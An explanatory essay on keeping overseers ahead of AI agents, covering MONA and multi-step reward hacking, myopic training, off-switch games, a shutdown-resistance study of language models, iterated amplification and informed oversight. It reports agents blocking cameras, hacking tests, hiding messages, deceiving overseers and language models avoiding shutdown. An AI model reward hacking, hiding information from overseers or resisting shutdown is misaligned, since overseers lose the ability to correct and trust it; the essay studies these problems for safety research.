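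The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so the agent was meant to score once, but it could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added. MONA avoided the hack, and letting the agent optimise over more steps made the hack more common. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. MONA also removed the hack when training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, which shows that it does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

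Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data for this grid. Agents from ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time, while MONA agents never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval, using two simple classifiers that predicted whether an action was part of intended or hacking behaviour. The best run again had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

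We can learn little from that result about whether MONA stays safe with a weak overseer. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. One classifier was also trained on examples of hacking, so somebody had to recognise the hack, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

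Farquhar and colleagues built all three original settings to bring out multi-step hacking. In a fourth setting, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions. The bidders tried collusion but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### What the overseer has to be good at

Blocking multi-step hacks does not require an overseer more capable than the agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which quantities an agent has an incentive to control when it chooses an action. The agent has this incentive if the action can affect its objective through that quantity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these quantities include every later state and reward, while in MONA they are only the immediate state, reward and approval. The theorem makes no assumption about how capable the overseer or the agent is.

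The overseer in the testing example did not need to realise that trivial tests were the start of a hack. If the overseer had rated both kinds of test 1.0, MONA would have rewarded them equally, while ordinary training would have favoured the trivial tests by 2.0 to 1.7. The theorem shows that MONA removes an incentive to hack, but it does not guarantee good behaviour, since the first step of a hack might earn high approval for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues consider that much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

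The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, a separate, unchanging copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward from that decision served as approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and nationality again affected decisions.

An overseer with better foresight can make MONA less safe. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. The safest but most restrictive option they list is for the overseer to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task without the agent. They generally prefer a looser version,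 in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubts that an overseer can predict well enough to train a competitive agent without being exposed to manipulation. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts his example of an agent that plans a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who sees the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve, while one who doesn't see it is worse at predicting the novel's effects. If the overseer rejects whatever they can't predict, the agent stays safe but becomes less useful. In the loan task, the overseer could give useful approval without predicting anything that might influence them, but this may not be true of plans that depend on persuading people.

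The overseer does need to be able to detect deception within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. MONA does nothing to prevent this, and under the theorem the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The subtly harmful plan in the first table would therefore still be chosen, and the overseer would not notice the failure.

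Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Smaller steps turn some single-step hacks into multi-step ones, which MONA can block. But a more capable agent can do more in each step, so the safe step size shrinks as the capability gap grows. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

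To perform as well as ordinary training, MONA needs an overseer who can foresee as much as ordinary training would discover. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a best policy if approval equals the future reward expected under the best possible policy. An overseer who could give that approval would already know the value of every action. The overseer's estimates need not be exact, as long as they rank the best action first.

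A more modest result can be proved for an ordinary expert. If approval equals the reward the expert would expect to earn by taking over after the agent's action, the agent will earn at least as much as the expert would alone. For example, a chess player who can accurately say how well they would do from any position might still overlook good moves during a game. An agent trained on those judgements considers every move and picks the one that leads to the position from which the player would do best. So an agent can outperform its overseer at the task, and the ability that matters in Christiano's limit is the overseer's skill at judging actions. The gain is still much smaller than full reinforcement learning can offer, because each choice improves on the expert by only one step.

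Ngo argues that myopic training requires too much of the overseer. AlphaGo's developers only had to write a rule for who won, whereas myopic training would have required them to understand the advantages of its moves in advance. Similarly, ordinary training can wait for the reply to an email before rewarding the agent that sent it. Defenders answer that when consequences take decades to appear, somebody has to predict them anyway, and that AI could assist the overseer, as in amplification. Farquhar and colleagues accept that agents trained with MONA will almost always get less measured reward, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for later systems whose hacks people could no longer detect.

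### Myopic training and myopic thinking

An agent trained myopically may still think far ahead. To predict which action the overseer will approve of, it may have to work out the action's long-term effects, just as the overseer does. Ngo makes the point with a short piece of algebra. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

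M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, makes the same actions optimal as myopic training on M. Approval therefore gives no special reason to expect a short-sighted agent. The algebra doesn't bring back the multi-step hack, though, because the new reward still comes from the overseer's approval and not from outcomes.

Hubinger wants the model's thinking itself to be myopic, meaning that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a person with AI assistance would say, and not by the output's consequences. A deceptive model behaves well now to gain something later, such as keeping its goals from being changed. A model that gives no weight to later consequences should have no reason to do this. Hubinger also hopes that an overseer could verify myopia more easily than the absence of deception.

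Watching the model's behaviour would not be enough. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) argues that an overseer can confirm a property of a model's behaviour only by testing every possible input, but could confirm a property of its internal workings by inspecting them. In the comments, he adds that myopia could make an imitator more useful. Without myopia, a model trained to imitate a person who consults that model might return blank answers, because blank answers would make the person easier to predict. He also warns that a capable model might only pretend to be myopic.

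*Open Problems with Myopia* describes how even a truly myopic agent could behave deceptively. In one example, an agent can press a button to gain 1 point now but lose 10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it, and refusing would resemble deception because the agent would be giving up reward now for more later. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. Each agent gets −9 points if they all press and 0 if they all refrain, so the agent may refrain even though it cares only about its own episode. A commenter on the essay replies that current reinforcement learning methods discourage this kind of cooperation if training includes similar situations.

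A short horizon doesn't necessarily limit the damage either. Commenting on evhub's post, the researcher Abram Demski points out that a powerful system optimizing only for the next second would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the other half. *Open Problems with Myopia* also acknowledges that researchers have no precise definition of myopic cognition, and without one an overseer can't know what to look for inside a model.

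## Why would an agent that knows better still defer to a human?

If training goes wrong, the overseer can still switch the agent off, as long as the agent allows it. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued that this changes if the agent is trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. When the human reaches for the switch, that agent has evidence that its plan is bad.

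### The off-switch game

The agent is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which is positive if the action would benefit them and negative if it would harm them. The human knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can bypass the off switch and act at once, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the agent off. Both want the best outcome for the human.

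A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. If E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], while the best the agent can do alone is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0 either. Therefore

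E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and deferring is never worse. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be positive or negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel, and thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user agrees 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the assistant is more confident that the booking is good, with a range of −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant still prefers to ask, but only by half a point.

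### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the action is worth +u with probability p, which is above one half, and −u otherwise. The human judges it correctly with probability q, independently of the agent's evidence. Acting yields pu − (1 − p)u, or (2p − 1)u. If the agent defers, a good action goes ahead with probability pq and a bad one with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so deferring yields

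pqu − (1 − p)(1 − q)u = (p + q − 1)u.

Suppose the human is right with probability q, the agent is right with probability p, and a right decision is worth u more than a wrong one. Deferring then changes the agent's expected payoff by (q − p)u, so the agent gains from deferring only if the human is more likely to be right than it is.

| Chance the agent is right (p) | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Deferring to a human who is right 90% of the time |
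|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2u | 0.6u | 0.5u |
| 0.95 | 0.9u | 0.95u | 0.85u |

The human is equally reliable in both rows. The weaker agent gains a lot by deferring to them, but the stronger one does better by bypassing the switch. Even with a perfect human, deferring gains the stronger agent only 0.05u, compared with 0.4u for the weaker one. The off-switch game is therefore a stronger-overseer argument, where strength means the ability to judge whether an action is good for the human.

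Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, pointing out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants, because that would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A later theorem about such agents, in *Human Control* (2023), still requires that the human never request an unnecessary shutdown.

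Unequal stakes change the comparison. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended it to any beliefs the agent might have. If a good action gains g on average, a bad one costs l, and the human is equally reliable about both, the agent should defer when

(1 − p)ql > p(1 − q)g.

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit they block by mistake. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the agent should defer if the harm from a bad action is more than about 2.1 times the benefit of a good one. With p = 0.999, the ratio has to exceed 111. An agent that thinks it might cause a catastrophe therefore has reason to defer to someone less reliable than itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) similarly argues that a human's request to shut down is a credible warning of rare disasters, and that an agent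 that cares about human preferences would take it seriously.

But the agent uses its own estimate of the stakes, and it is less willing to defer when that estimate is low. In the second hotel example, a bad booking loses only 5 on average and a good one gains 45. Neth calculates that an assistant that is 90% sure the booking is good should book without asking if the user's answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. A user who is right 98% of the time is therefore not reliable enough for the assistant to defer to.

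### Obedience and mistaken models

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an agent that receives a series of orders and learns the human's preferences from them. They proved that the best possible agent obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is not, the agent sometimes disobeys, and the human is better off on average. In simulations with ten possible actions per round, obedience fell as the agent learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Less rational humans were harder to learn from, but the agent eventually gained more by overruling them.

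These results assume that the agent has the right model of the human. When Milli and colleagues left out some features the human cared about, the agent disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. They proposed a trial period in which the agent obeys all orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the agent keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders helped when features were missing and didn't hurt performance in the long run when they weren't.

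*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove an agent's incentive to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, there is a 10% chance that the agent's formula for the human's preferences has a wrong sign. In half of those cases, the action the agent favours is actually worth −50 to the human. The faulty agent calculates that the action is worth at least 2 whatever the human prefers, and that shutting down is worth 0, so no order will make it shut down. This happens in 5% of cases and loses the human 2.5 points when averaged over all cases. Since the human can never gain more than 2 points, they lose on average whatever orders they give.

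If the agent is hard-coded to obey shutdown orders, the human can get an average of 0.9. But the faulty agent ignores the human again if it can find a way around the situations where the switch works. Carey also describes a case that would defeat the trial period, in which an agent that mistakes two different actions for the same one could predict every order perfectly, then carry out the worse action every time.

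The human may see exactly what is going wrong and still be unable to stop it, because the agent treats the order to shut down as a mistake.

### Do humans keep an advantage about their own values?

A common reply is that an agent can have reason to defer to a human who is less capable overall. Wängberg and colleagues note that an agent may be more rational and process data faster, but know less about the human's preferences, which the human knows "by definition". For example, an agent that is excellent at medicine may still not know which side effects a patient would accept.

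The patient's knowledge of their own values is not enough, though, if they can't tell what the treatment will do. Suppose a plan leads to one of two outcomes, and the human wants exactly one of them and always knows which. The agent predicts the outcome correctly 99% of the time and guesses the human's wishes correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of judging the plan correctly is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892,

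since two mistakes cancel out. If the human predicts the outcome correctly only 70% of the time, then q is 0.7 and the agent should act. But if the agent tells the human which outcome it expects, and the human believes it, q rises to 0.99 and the agent should defer.

The reply therefore works if the agent can explain its plan honestly and the human can understand the explanation. Both conditions become harder to ensure as the capability gap grows. The advantage also disappears if the agent learns the human's wishes perfectly, because p then reaches 0.99 as well.

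*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proved more general results for a rational human when each player sees only part of the situation. If the human knows everything the agent knows, there is a best joint strategy in which the agent always defers, and if the agent knows everything the human knows, there is one in which it never defers. The original game is an example of the first case because the human's preferences are private and the agent has no private information.

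When both have private information, the agent may defer only some of the time. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete files using code that the agent has obtained. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
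|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The human and the agent do better if the agent runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, which yields 1.75. So the agent sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human who shares its goal and knows something it doesn't. Garber and colleagues use a variant of this game to show that giving the human more information can make the agent ask less often. When the agent asks about only one type of code, the human can infer the type from being asked, and a better-informed human can make more use of that signal.

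These results assume that asking carries no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds penalties for asking and overseeing, and considers a human who learns nothing from being asked. In its shutdown example, the agent asks only if it has seen a sign of danger, thinks the human is likely enough to object, and knows that the human already considers danger likely enough to be worth checking. The agent therefore has no reason to ask when it sees a danger the human doesn't expect.

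Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raise a further objection, the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is uncertain about human values has a reason to study humans, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would have a reason to ask about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

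Defenders answer that an agent which has correctly learned what people want should sometimes refuse an order, as a good parent refuses a toddler. This is reasonable if the agent learned correctly, but people most need an off switch when it didn't. Neth adds that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. If human signals can be misleading, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about those values, which may be just as hard to specify. Even an agent that always wants to learn more may not defer. If the hotel user's answers are wrong 2% of the time, the assistant loses nothing by listening to them, but it will book the room whatever the user says.

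### Deference as a fixed disposition

Other proposals make the agent accept shutdown however confident it is, so the comparison between p and q no longer matters. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of built-in goals, such as keeping the off switch working, that take strict priority over the task. It proves that an agent with these goals will accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this guarantee doesn't require uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead alters an existing goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. Approval-directed agents also follow the overseer's judgement without needing to doubt their own.

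It is difficult to build an agent that both defers to humans and pursues goals competently. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Roughly, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button will try to stop people from pressing it.

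One way to avoid this is to train an agent to have no preference between futures of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in a small grid where they could make the episode longer. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long episodes, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that such an agent will keep choosing the short episode half the time, however many more coins the long one offers.

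Thorstad also reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, which have since been replaced by newer ones, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of trials. When they were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. In this test, deference depended heavily on how clearly the instructions put shutdown ahead of the task.

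A fixed disposition to defer doesn't require the overseer to be smarter than the agent, because the agent's reason to defer doesn't weaken as it becomes more capable. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligent agent would have to accept constraints it could overcome, and that getting it to genuinely value them is the original alignment problem. The human also has to know when to intervene, since even a perfectly obedient agent will carry out a harmful plan if the plan looks good to the human.

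## Does amplification keep the overseer ahead of the agent?

A human who can't judge an agent's plans alone might be able to with the agent's help. Christiano proposed this in 2014 as a way to find good overseers for approval-directed agents. An overseer who thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly smarter than they are, and that agent can then help supervise a smarter one. He called this bootstrapping and expected it to continue until the available technology, not the overseer, limited the agent's intelligence.

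80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview he gave while working at OpenAI, includes the example of an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies the design with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up whatever the AI could do that they can't understand. Christiano wanted an overseer who could follow the physics. Early in training, a human is smarter than the AI and can train it alone. Later the human consults several copies of the AI, in the hope that the overseer will "always be smarter than the AI they're trying to train". By the end the human does very little, and the overseer is mostly copies of the AI.

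### How the loop works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training algorithm called iterated amplification. It needs a human, H, and a model, M, and it repeats three steps:

1. H receives a question and splits it into smaller ones. Copies of M answer these, and H combines their answers into a final answer. H and the copies together form the overseer, Amp(M).
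2. The developer trains a new model to give Amp(M)'s final answers directly. This is distillation, in which one fast model learns to reproduce the answers of a slow team.
3. The new model becomes M, and H starts again with better assistants.

Suppose H has to decide which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A model trained on people's opinions would copy their mistakes, and training one on results would mean waiting ten years for each data point. H instead asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. A copy of M can estimate construction costs by finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how much disruption a faster service is worth, and Christiano and colleagues want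 the model to learn those judgements from H while it learns to forecast. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because the new model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one copy alone.

M answers at random at first, so H works alone and the first distilled model learns only H's simplest answers. H can then use those answers to tackle slightly harder questions. Suppose that H always asks M three questions and that every distillation is perfect. The first model then reproduces the answers of one person, the second reproduces those of a person with three assistants (four people in all), and the tenth reproduces those of a tree of 29,524 people.

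Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an enormous tree of people, each of whom can consult others, who can consult others in turn. The argument for its safety is that its goals can come only from people. Hubinger adds that a model would need infinite data, size and training time to match HCH exactly, and that the people in the tree might still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

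Real people could not answer enough questions to train a model this way, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which question H would ask next and how H would combine the answers. They expected this to take much less data than learning the whole task, because splitting a question is easier than answering it without help.

The developer can also use Amp(M) to score the new model's answers instead of supplying answers for it to copy, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would do so. Hubinger points out that an imitator copies both what people value and how they pursue it, while a model that maximises a learned reward might do things no person would have thought of. Scoring therefore brings back the risk of reward hacking.

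### Does the new model stay below its overseer?

Amp(M) should be at least as capable as M, because H can always pass on M's own answer. In the version that Hubinger analyses, Amp(M) also inspects the new model for deception whenever the developer changes the target, which is the system the new model learns to imitate. A reader asked him whether this guarantees a stronger overseer, given that the model might outgrow its target. He replied that the guarantee covers only the overseer and the target. The design ensures that

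overseer ≥ target,

but nothing ensures that

target ≥ new model,

so it doesn't follow that the overseer is at least as strong as the new model.

The model can get ahead of its overseer by compressing the team's work into something more efficient. Hubinger considers this compression necessary because the method would otherwise be too inefficient to compete with other ways of training AI, so developers can't simply prohibit it.

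An imitator may also need more ability than the original has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building a program that plays Go exactly like the Japanese master Shūsaku would be harder than building one that beats him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model that perfectly reproduces a team's answers must have all the team's relevant abilities and may have others.

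Christiano's argument is an induction that starts with a human, H, who is smarter than the AI. The models in the 2018 experiments began with random behaviour, so they learned what they knew during the procedure. Developers now usually start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which may know more than H about many questions before the procedure begins.

A model that overtakes its overseer can also affect later rounds, because it becomes one of the next overseer's assistants. Hubinger was also asked whether a model might weaken the checks it would later help carry out. He answered that a human still takes part and that the developer should use the older target model, not the new one, for the inspection. But he said he relies mainly on verifying that the model is myopic, since a myopic model would have no reason to sabotage a later check. The inspections have to be frequent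 because a model may start to hide its deception once it becomes deceptive, so the overseer has the best chance of catching deception just as it appears.

### Informed oversight

An overseer who stays smarter than the agent can still miss something the agent knows. For example, an overseer who writes better than the agent may approve a plagiarised story, because they would have to search every book to find the source, while the agent needed only one book to copy from. Informed oversight is the problem of ensuring that the overseer knows everything the agent knows about whether an action is good.

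Arbital gives several other cases in which a strong overseer cannot reward a weak agent correctly. In one, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions but shows the overseer only part of its answer. The overseer can also solve the puzzle but will probably find a different solution, so it can't tell whether the agent's partial answer belongs to any complete one. In another, the agent should produce pictures of cats with no hidden messages. If the overseer can't detect the messages, it has to give every picture the same score, and the agent has no incentive to leave the messages out.

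Two further examples use a one-way function such as SHA-256, which converts any text into a string. The conversion is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. In the first example, the agent should output a string made from a text that begins with 111. The agent can do this easily, but an overseer who sees only the string can't check where it came from. The agent could prove it by revealing the text. In the second example, the agent should output a string that was *not* made from any short text beginning with 111. An honest agent picks a string at random, so it has no text to reveal as proof. Writing an original story resembles the second task. Naming the source proves that a story is a copy, but there is no equally short proof that it isn't, and an agent that copied has no reason to name the source.

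One remedy is to show the overseer the agent's reasoning as well as its action. This requires the overseer to understand how the agent thinks, whereas Arbital's article seeks a solution that would work for many kinds of agent. Christiano has suggested that the agent could share its parameters with an assistant trained to explain the agent's decisions, so that the assistant would also have access to whatever the agent had worked out.

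### Ascription universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a standard, called ascription universality, for how much an overseer would have to know to rule out such surprises. The standard compares the overseer's beliefs with those ascribed to any simpler computation, including the agent and the process that trained it.

The overseer's beliefs are the answers it gives when someone asks. A computation might not answer honestly, or at all, so the definition allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may imply that it expects a certain line of play to favour black. If a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, it can be said to know that the number is prime. An attribution is reasonable when the interpreter doesn't have to do the hard part of working out the answer,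 so a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

Let E stand for our own expectations, E_A for the overseer's and E_C for the computation's. The overseer "epistemically dominates" the computation, from our point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

for every bounded quantity X and every simply defined fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever we learn about what the overseer and the computation believe, our best estimate of X is the one we expect the overseer to give.

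For instance, suppose an agent has designed a computer, and we want to know whether the design contains a working back door. The overseer puts the probability at 5%, and the agent puts it at 90%. If the overseer dominates the agent, our own estimate should be 5%, because we trust that the overseer has already taken account of everything that led the agent to 90%. If the agent's opinion would raise our estimate even to 10%, the overseer does not dominate the agent. A system is ascription universal if it dominates every computation when given somewhat more computing power than that computation uses.

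An overseer whose expectations about actions we trust over the agent's and our own would solve the informed oversight problem. The overseer rewards each action according to how good they expect it to be, and the agent chooses the action with the highest reward, so we should expect that action to be the best one available. For example, if the agent knows that its story is copied, the overseer knows it too and gives it a low reward. The argument requires much more than an overseer who is smarter in general, because it fails if the agent knows even one relevant fact that the overseer doesn't.

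Some computations are hard to dominate. Christiano imagines a program that answers questions about a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer has to work out which atoms make up Alice and infer facts about her from how those atoms move.

Christiano gives a stranger example, in which a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row and its matching column represent an event, and each entry represents the probability that two events both occur. The entries must satisfy certain constraints. For example, if events i and j together imply event k, then i and j can't be more likely to occur together than i and k. Among the tables that satisfy the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest determinant,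 a number calculated from all the entries, and reads the forecast from one corner. The overseer can see from the program's track record that its forecasts are good. But the rest of the table may be just as informative, and its rows aren't labeled with the events they represent. Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner could identify the events by looking for the interpretation that best explains why the method succeeds, though he calls his discussion speculative. He worries more about opaque methods that "just work" than about agents that design other agents, because the overseer could follow the designing agent's reasons.

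Universality depends on whose expectations E represents, since an overseer can't dominate from our point of view unless it knows every fact we know. Universality also covers only what the agent knows now. An agent might have learned to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has publicly factored, without ever having thought about what it will do then. The overseer would have no belief to match, so Christiano wants a separate search for situations in which the agent would behave unacceptably. Hubinger raises the similar problem that training might find a deceptive strategy and store only the resulting behaviour, like entries in a table. Nobody would attribute a deceptive belief to the table, so the overseer has to dominate the whole training process as well as the finished agent.

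Christiano asked separately whether an ideal version of HCH or debate would be universal and whether a version that developers could build would be. To make the buildable version universal, he considered letting the overseer train alongside the agent, look up examples in its training data and inspect its internal workings. He doubted that any of these would be enough without some further idea.

### Yudkowsky's objections

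Yudkowsky objected to amplification in a written exchange with Christiano. Christiano had described a version of the team in which each member works for a single day and passes messages to others, and nobody sees the whole task. Yudkowsky compared this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, good people can't make a plan good by carrying out small steps of it if none of them understands the plan.

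Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not always make an aligned whole, and said his argument doesn't assume they do. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. Yudkowsky replied that a large enough team might run something like an evolutionary search for whatever its members approve of. The search could be much smarter than the members, and he would expect it to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that this would defeat the purpose. The capability gap that amplification is supposed to remove would then reappear inside the overseer, between the team's combined reasoning and the people meant to guide it.

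Another objection concerns side effects. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Reinforcement learning rewards what the developer can test, so the program may also do things that the tests miss. Yudkowsky liked amplification because exact imitation would avoid this problem. A perfect copy of a person's behaviour has exactly the same properties as the original.

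He doubted that the advantage would survive imperfect copying. A copy that differed from Christiano only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. But if the copy were only accurate enough to fool human testers, it could have any flaw they can't see. And an AI capable of very accurate imitation might already be a dangerous superintelligence, so developers would need a way to control it before amplification could start.

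Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't counting on it. He wanted imperfect copies to be less competent without becoming harmful. To deal with hidden side effects, he relied on informed oversight and on methods for finding the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly. Both need an overseer smarter than the agent, and he expected amplification to provide one at each round. He said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could convince him that either method was impossible. The argument for amplification therefore depends on the overseer being smarter than the agent at every round. If the overseer falls behind in one round, the argument no longer supports the rounds after it.

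Yudkowsky also recalled an earlier proposal to train a million different predictors and discard the unfaithful ones by comparing their predictions with what real people did. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal, since developers who skipped the precautions would get ahead. He had become pessimistic about using many predictors and more hopeful about verifying and inspecting a single model. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification could not produce an aligned, powerful AI unless its developers already had one, though he still wanted Christiano's work to receive more money. Christiano thought the difficulties were real but would also affect the alternatives Yudkowsky preferred.

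### Can people split hard problems into small pieces?

The main question the two needed to settle was whether a team of limited thinkers, given enough members, can do any kind of reasoning. Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that has no simple everyday analogy. He considered agents that each exist for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the end. He could not see how any number of them would invent the method, unless they were mechanically carrying out the steps of a smarter program that none of them understood. In that case, their good intentions would not influence the result.

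Christiano answered that people who each have little time would still eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, then running the experiment. He conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. Yudkowsky had made the same point with a Go program whose moves improve with more computing time, but only up to a limit. Repeatedly distilling the results of its longer computations won't take it past that limit, because it can judge moves only by its own evaluations. AlphaGo avoided this problem because the rules of Go determine who won.

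Christiano and colleagues make a more practical case for splitting problems. Organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model are easier to organise than people. They have no conflicting interests or office politics, and they can work one after another on problems that don't divide into parallel parts. H can also look at a long document a little at a time, so the team could handle a question about material that no single person could read. Because the final model learns only from the team's answers, it may find a way to solve the problem as a whole instead of in pieces.

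Hubinger considers the possibility that some problems need a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. Amplification would then produce a model that couldn't solve them. This would be a mild safety failure, but it would pressure developers to get the missing ability elsewhere. Two of the proposals Hubinger compares add reinforcement learning to amplification, which again allows strategies that the overseer did not foresee.

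The 2018 experiments tested the training loop but not the claim about people. Christiano and colleagues chose five small computing problems and replaced the human with a hand-written program that knew how to split each one. In one problem, a rule called σ rearranges up to 64 items, and the model has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The program halves the number of applications:

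σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

To find where x goes after eight applications, it queries a copy of the model for where x goes after four, then for where that result goes after four more. The other problems included finding the shortest route through a network and the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

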